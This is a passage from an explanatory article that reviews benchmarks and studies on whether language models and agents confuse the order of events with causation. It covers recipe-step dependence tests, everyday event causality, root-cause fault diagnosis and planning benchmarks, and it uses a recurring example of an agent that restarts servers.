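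The agent could do the same by deciding at random which faults to restart for. A few flips are enough for a light switch because its effect is large and immediate. But the agent would need about 6,000 faults in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a two-percentage-point difference, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions.

### Which steps depend on each other?

*CAT-Bench* (Lal, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models confuse order with dependence by asking them whether one step in a recipe *must* happen before or after another. The order is necessary if the earlier step produces something the later one needs. In a recipe for shortcakes, the dough has to go on the baking tray before the cakes can cool on a rack. But the cook can beat the cream for the filling before or after adding sugar to the dough, even though the recipe has to list one of these steps first.

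The test has 4,260 questions about 57 recipes. The main set contains 2,840, half about dependent steps and half about independent ones. The other 1,420 appear to repeat the questions about independent steps, with the two steps swapped in the recipe.

The table gives results for the main set. F1 is the average for the two answers, and guessing would score about 0.50.

| Model and prompt | Dependent pairs recognised | Independent pairs called dependent | F1 |
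|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, answer only | 50% | 31% | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, answer only | 92% | 81% | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o, answer and explanation | 86% | 43% | 0.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, answer only | 77% | 63% | 0.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, answer and explanation | 93% | 46% | 0.73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answer only | 76% | 54% | 0.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answer and explanation | 97% | 56% | 0.68 |

Most models were biased towards predicting that one step depended on the other. When not asked for an explanation, GPT-4o predicted a dependence for 92% of the dependent pairs and 81% of the independent ones, so it barely distinguished them. Asking for an explanation helped most models, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved only by identifying more real dependences and still predicted just as many false ones.

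The explanations themselves can't have produced this gain, because the models wrote them after answering. Presumably the request for an explanation changed how the models answered. When GPT-4o had to reason before answering, its F1 was only 0.60. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering, did best with 0.80, but it too was better at recognising dependence than independence.

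The answers were also inconsistent. If the tray must come before the rack, the rack must come after the tray, yet even the most consistent of the nine main models, GPT-4o without explanations, gave contradictory answers on about a fifth of the pairs. Its 80% consistency is only slightly higher than the roughly 77% expected from a model that answered "yes" equally often but answered each version of a question independently.

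Lal and colleagues suspect that the models use the order of the steps as a shortcut, but this can't be the whole explanation. A model that always treated the later step as dependent on the earlier one would answer "yes" both before and after the recipe steps were swapped. GPT-4o gave the same answer for only 48% of the pairs, so it must also have reacted to which action came first, perhaps because one order is more common in recipes.

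A false dependence does little harm when a cook is following a recipe, since it only delays beating the cream. Missing a real one can ruin the cake. False dependences do more harm when someone has to change a plan, because they make useless steps look necessary. An agent that thinks every repair depends on a restart will never find out that it can skip the restart.

### Newer tests of plans

There seem to be no published results on these recipe questions for current models. The closest successor, *ISO-Bench* (Sadana, Lal and Zhou, 2025), is harder because it replaces one of the steps with a picture. It shows models a frame from an instructional video and several written steps, then asks whether the pictured step had to come before or after them.

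The best model, OpenAI's o3, had an F1 of 0.62, while people scored 0.98 on a sample of the questions. GPT-4o-mini called 76% of the independent steps dependent when it gave only an answer. o3 did so for 39%, and it missed real dependences just as often, so its errors show no general bias towards dependence. In a sample of 100 wrong answers from GPT-4o and o3, 38 came from misreading the picture or confusing it with another step, not from a mistake about causes.

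A yes-or-no answer doesn't show whether a model knows why one step needs another. In one task from *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026), which is about physical actions, models must explain the dependency. Answers score low if they describe only a loose continuity between the steps and omit what makes the later one possible.

### Usual order in everyday activities

Even familiar activities contain many events that regularly follow one another without a direct causal link. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2024) built a test around this problem in *COLD*. In their example, a traveler checks in her luggage, finds the gate and later waits at the luggage belt. She does all three because she wants to fly somewhere, so seeing any one of these events makes the others more likely.

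To find out which events cause which, they change one event and leave the intention alone, as in the restart example. If the airline made the passenger check in a bag that she had planned to carry on, she would have to wait at the baggage belt after landing, but she would look for the gate either way. Checking in the bag therefore causes the wait but not the search for the gate, although it normally comes before both.

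The researchers combined many people's written descriptions of each activity and worked out by hand which events affect which. From these they can generate about nine million questions about which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. For example, is coming home with the ingredients or going to the kitchen the more likely effect of going to the store to buy cake mix? Both usually happen after the shopping, so knowing the usual order isn't enough. The answer is coming home with the ingredients, because a cook who already has them will still go to the kitchen.

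Joshi, Ahmad and Modi report that models struggled with these questions even though the activities are trivial for people. They tested open models with up to eight billion parameters, so their result is weak evidence about current models. As in COPA, the questions also never require a model to conclude that an event had no effect.

The line between cause and usual sequence is less clear than the test suggests. The researchers say it is a mistake to call boarding the plane a cause of waiting at the belt, but by their own comparison it looks like one, because a passenger kept off the plane would never reach the belt. Many people would call boarding a condition for the wait rather than its cause, but someone planning a trip needs to know about conditions too.

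### A plausible story about the cause

A model can also support a false causal claim with made-up steps between the two events. For example, the agent might generate the explanation that the restart freed some memory, which let a stuck program continue, which cleared the fault. Each step is believable, but the fault could have cleared without the restart.

Language models easily produce causal stories. In *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, nine models wrote 16,230 causal chains to explain 276 cause-and-effect claims from Reddit and X. In one chain, climate change shifts the seasons, species' reproductive cycles no longer match them, and populations decline, which puts the species at risk of extinction.

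The models confirmed most of the links when asked about each one separately, but their answers were less consistent for reversed links. Rewording a question from "Does A cause B?" to "Is B caused by A?" produced disagreement scores of 0.09 to 0.24 for the original links and 0.25 to 0.51 for the reversed ones, where 0 means identical answers.

Ten students then judged 36 of the chains, four to a chain. By majority vote, they accepted every link in 27 chains and found 24 coherent overall, but they agreed with one another barely more than chance would predict (kappas of 0.08 and 0.04). If people can't agree on whether a chain holds, a chain that sounds right is poor evidence that an action will work.

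### Diagnosing faults from records

Fault diagnosis tests causal reasoning more directly because researchers know which fault they are looking for. Large websites run on many small programs that depend on one another, so a fault in one can trigger alerts in others. The first or loudest alert may come from a program that works properly but depends on the faulty one.

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) gave six open models lists of alerts and a map of the system. The models' reasoning failures included making causal claims without evidence, naming causes that came after their effects, and blaming the program that reported a symptom.

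One of their results shows that a model can give plausible explanations far more often than correct ones. Llama 3.3 was tested on the harder of two sets of faults and could look up parts of the map. Its first answer described a possible path for the fault through the system in 54% of cases, but named the right component and type of fault in only 0.3%. The best model in this test, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, named both correctly in 3.5% of cases, and guessing would do so in about 0.1%. All six models are far weaker than the best ones of late 2026.

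Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, tested a rule that treats order as evidence of cause. They had GPT-5.2 diagnose 78 faults from half-hour windows of system data and told it to favour whichever anomaly began first, on the assumption that later ones were more likely to be its consequences.

The model solved 11 cases with this rule and 19 without it. Deleting the rule led the model to solve 11 cases it had missed and miss 3 it had solved. The earliest anomaly may often have been left over from a previous fault, though Gopal and Krishnan didn't test this explanation. Their result comes from a single run, and if the rule made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would occur about 6% of the time.

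The rule affected how well the model dated faults as well as how well it identified their causes. A case often counts as solved only if the model also gives the fault's starting time to within a minute, and without the rule the typical timing error fell from 700 seconds to 34. Some of the improvement may come from dating faults better. Because people wrote the rule, the experiment shows how much relying on order can hurt performance, but not that GPT-5.2 would rely on order without being told to.

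Giving the model knowledge of particular faults helped more than deleting the rule. Gopal and Krishnan extracted 158 rules from earlier incidents, mostly about how to recognise and distinguish faults. With these rules, the model solved 28 of the 78 cases. Seven of the rules explicitly override the preference for the earliest anomaly.

Another way to stop a model from confusing order with cause is to make it write down which is which. In *From Document Layout to Causal Topology*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked models about complicated timelines, including what would have happened if some event had not occurred. GPT-5.4 answered 51.3% correctly. This rose to 70.4% with a method that first turns the text into a graph, with arrows for causal links and none between events that merely overlap or follow one another. Leaving out the step that organises the graph lowered the score to 63.1%.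 Yang and colleagues didn't test the separation of causes from sequences by itself, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from that separation.

### Predicting harm before acting

To avoid harm, an agent has to predict what its action will do, whereas diagnosis explains something that has already happened. Some researchers give agents access to a world model, a system that simulates the result of an action before the agent takes it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that many agents tend not to use one even when it would improve their predictions.

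Agents can also imagine the results of their actions themselves, but this adds limited new information. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in a simulated household, much of the benefit came from restating what the agent already knew. If so, an agent that wrongly believes restarting fixes a problem will probably imagine the restart working. The paper also warns that agents may trust optimistic predictions and attempt actions that aren't possible in the current situation. It recommends checking with the environment or a stronger model first.

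Giving an agent predictions about the future may not make it safer. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) compares agents that receive no predictions with agents that can consider them and agents whose actions are restricted by them. The effects on safety were inconsistent, and errors in the predictions explain only part of this. Agents evidently need both accurate predictions and the ability to use them well.

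### Can agents correct the mistake by acting?

On one view, a model that reads sequence as cause will plan badly and learn the wrong lessons from experience. In the restart example, a false lesson could survive because, after 20 restarts, the agent will typically have about 16 notes of apparent success, each seeming to confirm the last. The experiments with invented events, in which Llama 2 inferred causes from time order alone, suggest that a model could also mistake sequence for cause when reading text. A model that treats correlations as causes could pick up similar errors from other people's reports.

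The opposite confusion would also be harmful. If restarts raised the chance of recovery from 20% to 82%, an agent that read its notes as only a sequence of events would fail to learn that restarting greatly improves the chance of recovery.

The other position is that agents don't have to rely on reading, because they can act and see what happens. An agent that fixes a program can undo its change and check whether the error returns. Lange and Kording argue that such interventions often make it unnecessary to infer causes from observation. Poor relation labels also don't seem to prevent good planning. In *StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote instructions for everyday tasks, and a judging model found no critical failure in 92% of them.

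This second argument is convincing when effects are large, quick and reversible, as they often are in programming. It is much weaker for small effects, which an agent could detect only after thousands of trials, and for harm that appears late or can't be undone. The agent also has to recognize that its explanation might be wrong. If it is sure that the restart fixed the fault, it has no reason to test that by leaving the next fault alone.

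Success on tasks doesn't show that an agent has learned the right causes either. The agent that always restarts the server clears 82% of faults within ten minutes, while one that has learned that restarts hardly matter, and so waits, clears 80%. A test that counted only cleared faults would favour the first agent. The test would also have to penalise needless restarts to reveal the difference in what the agents have learned.

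### Are the same models good at both?

No published study seems to compare how well models distinguish cause from sequence in text with how well the same models choose actions. StepBench, which uses 6,885 sets of instructions from wikiHow, comes closest. In one task, models put shuffled steps back in order, and in another they write complete instructions from the goal alone. The table gives percentages for some of the models.

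| Model | Exact order recovered | Valid instructions written |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.0 | 92.1 |
| Command A Reasoning | 51.8 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 48.6 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, original version | 38.0 | 11.2 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, later instruction-tuned version | 35.2 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 53.6 |

Across 14 configurations of 12 models, the two scores rank the models almost identically (ρ = 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match). But scores on all five smaller tasks in StepBench correlate strongly with the quality of the full instructions, probably because stronger models are generally better at everything. The skills don't always go together, since the two small Qwen3 models order steps about equally well but differ enormously in the quality of the instructions they write.

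Ordering steps is also a poor test of whether a model recognises causes. A model can learn from many recipes that people usually preheat the oven first without knowing which steps depend on it. It can also understand the dependences and still lose marks for swapping two steps that work in either order. Such swaps may partly explain why GPT-5.6 Sol recovered the exact order of only 33% of procedures with nine or more steps. Nobody carried out the instructions that the models wrote, and the judging model agreed with the majority of human judges only 82.5% of the time.

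*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) presents evidence that planning involves two distinct abilities, based on eight tasks that include deciding whether an action is possible and working out what it would change. A model's understanding of causal relations may relate differently to each ability.

A direct test could put a model in charge of simulated servers. In one version, restarting a server would raise its chance of recovery by two percentage points, and in another by 60. Researchers would first ask the model whether notes such as "restarted, then cleared" say that the restart fixed the fault or only that it came first. They would then count how often the model restarts servers and check whether it ever leaves a fault alone to see what happens. If the models that misread the notes as causal also kept restarting servers in the two-point version, that would be good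 evidence that the confusion affects their actions.
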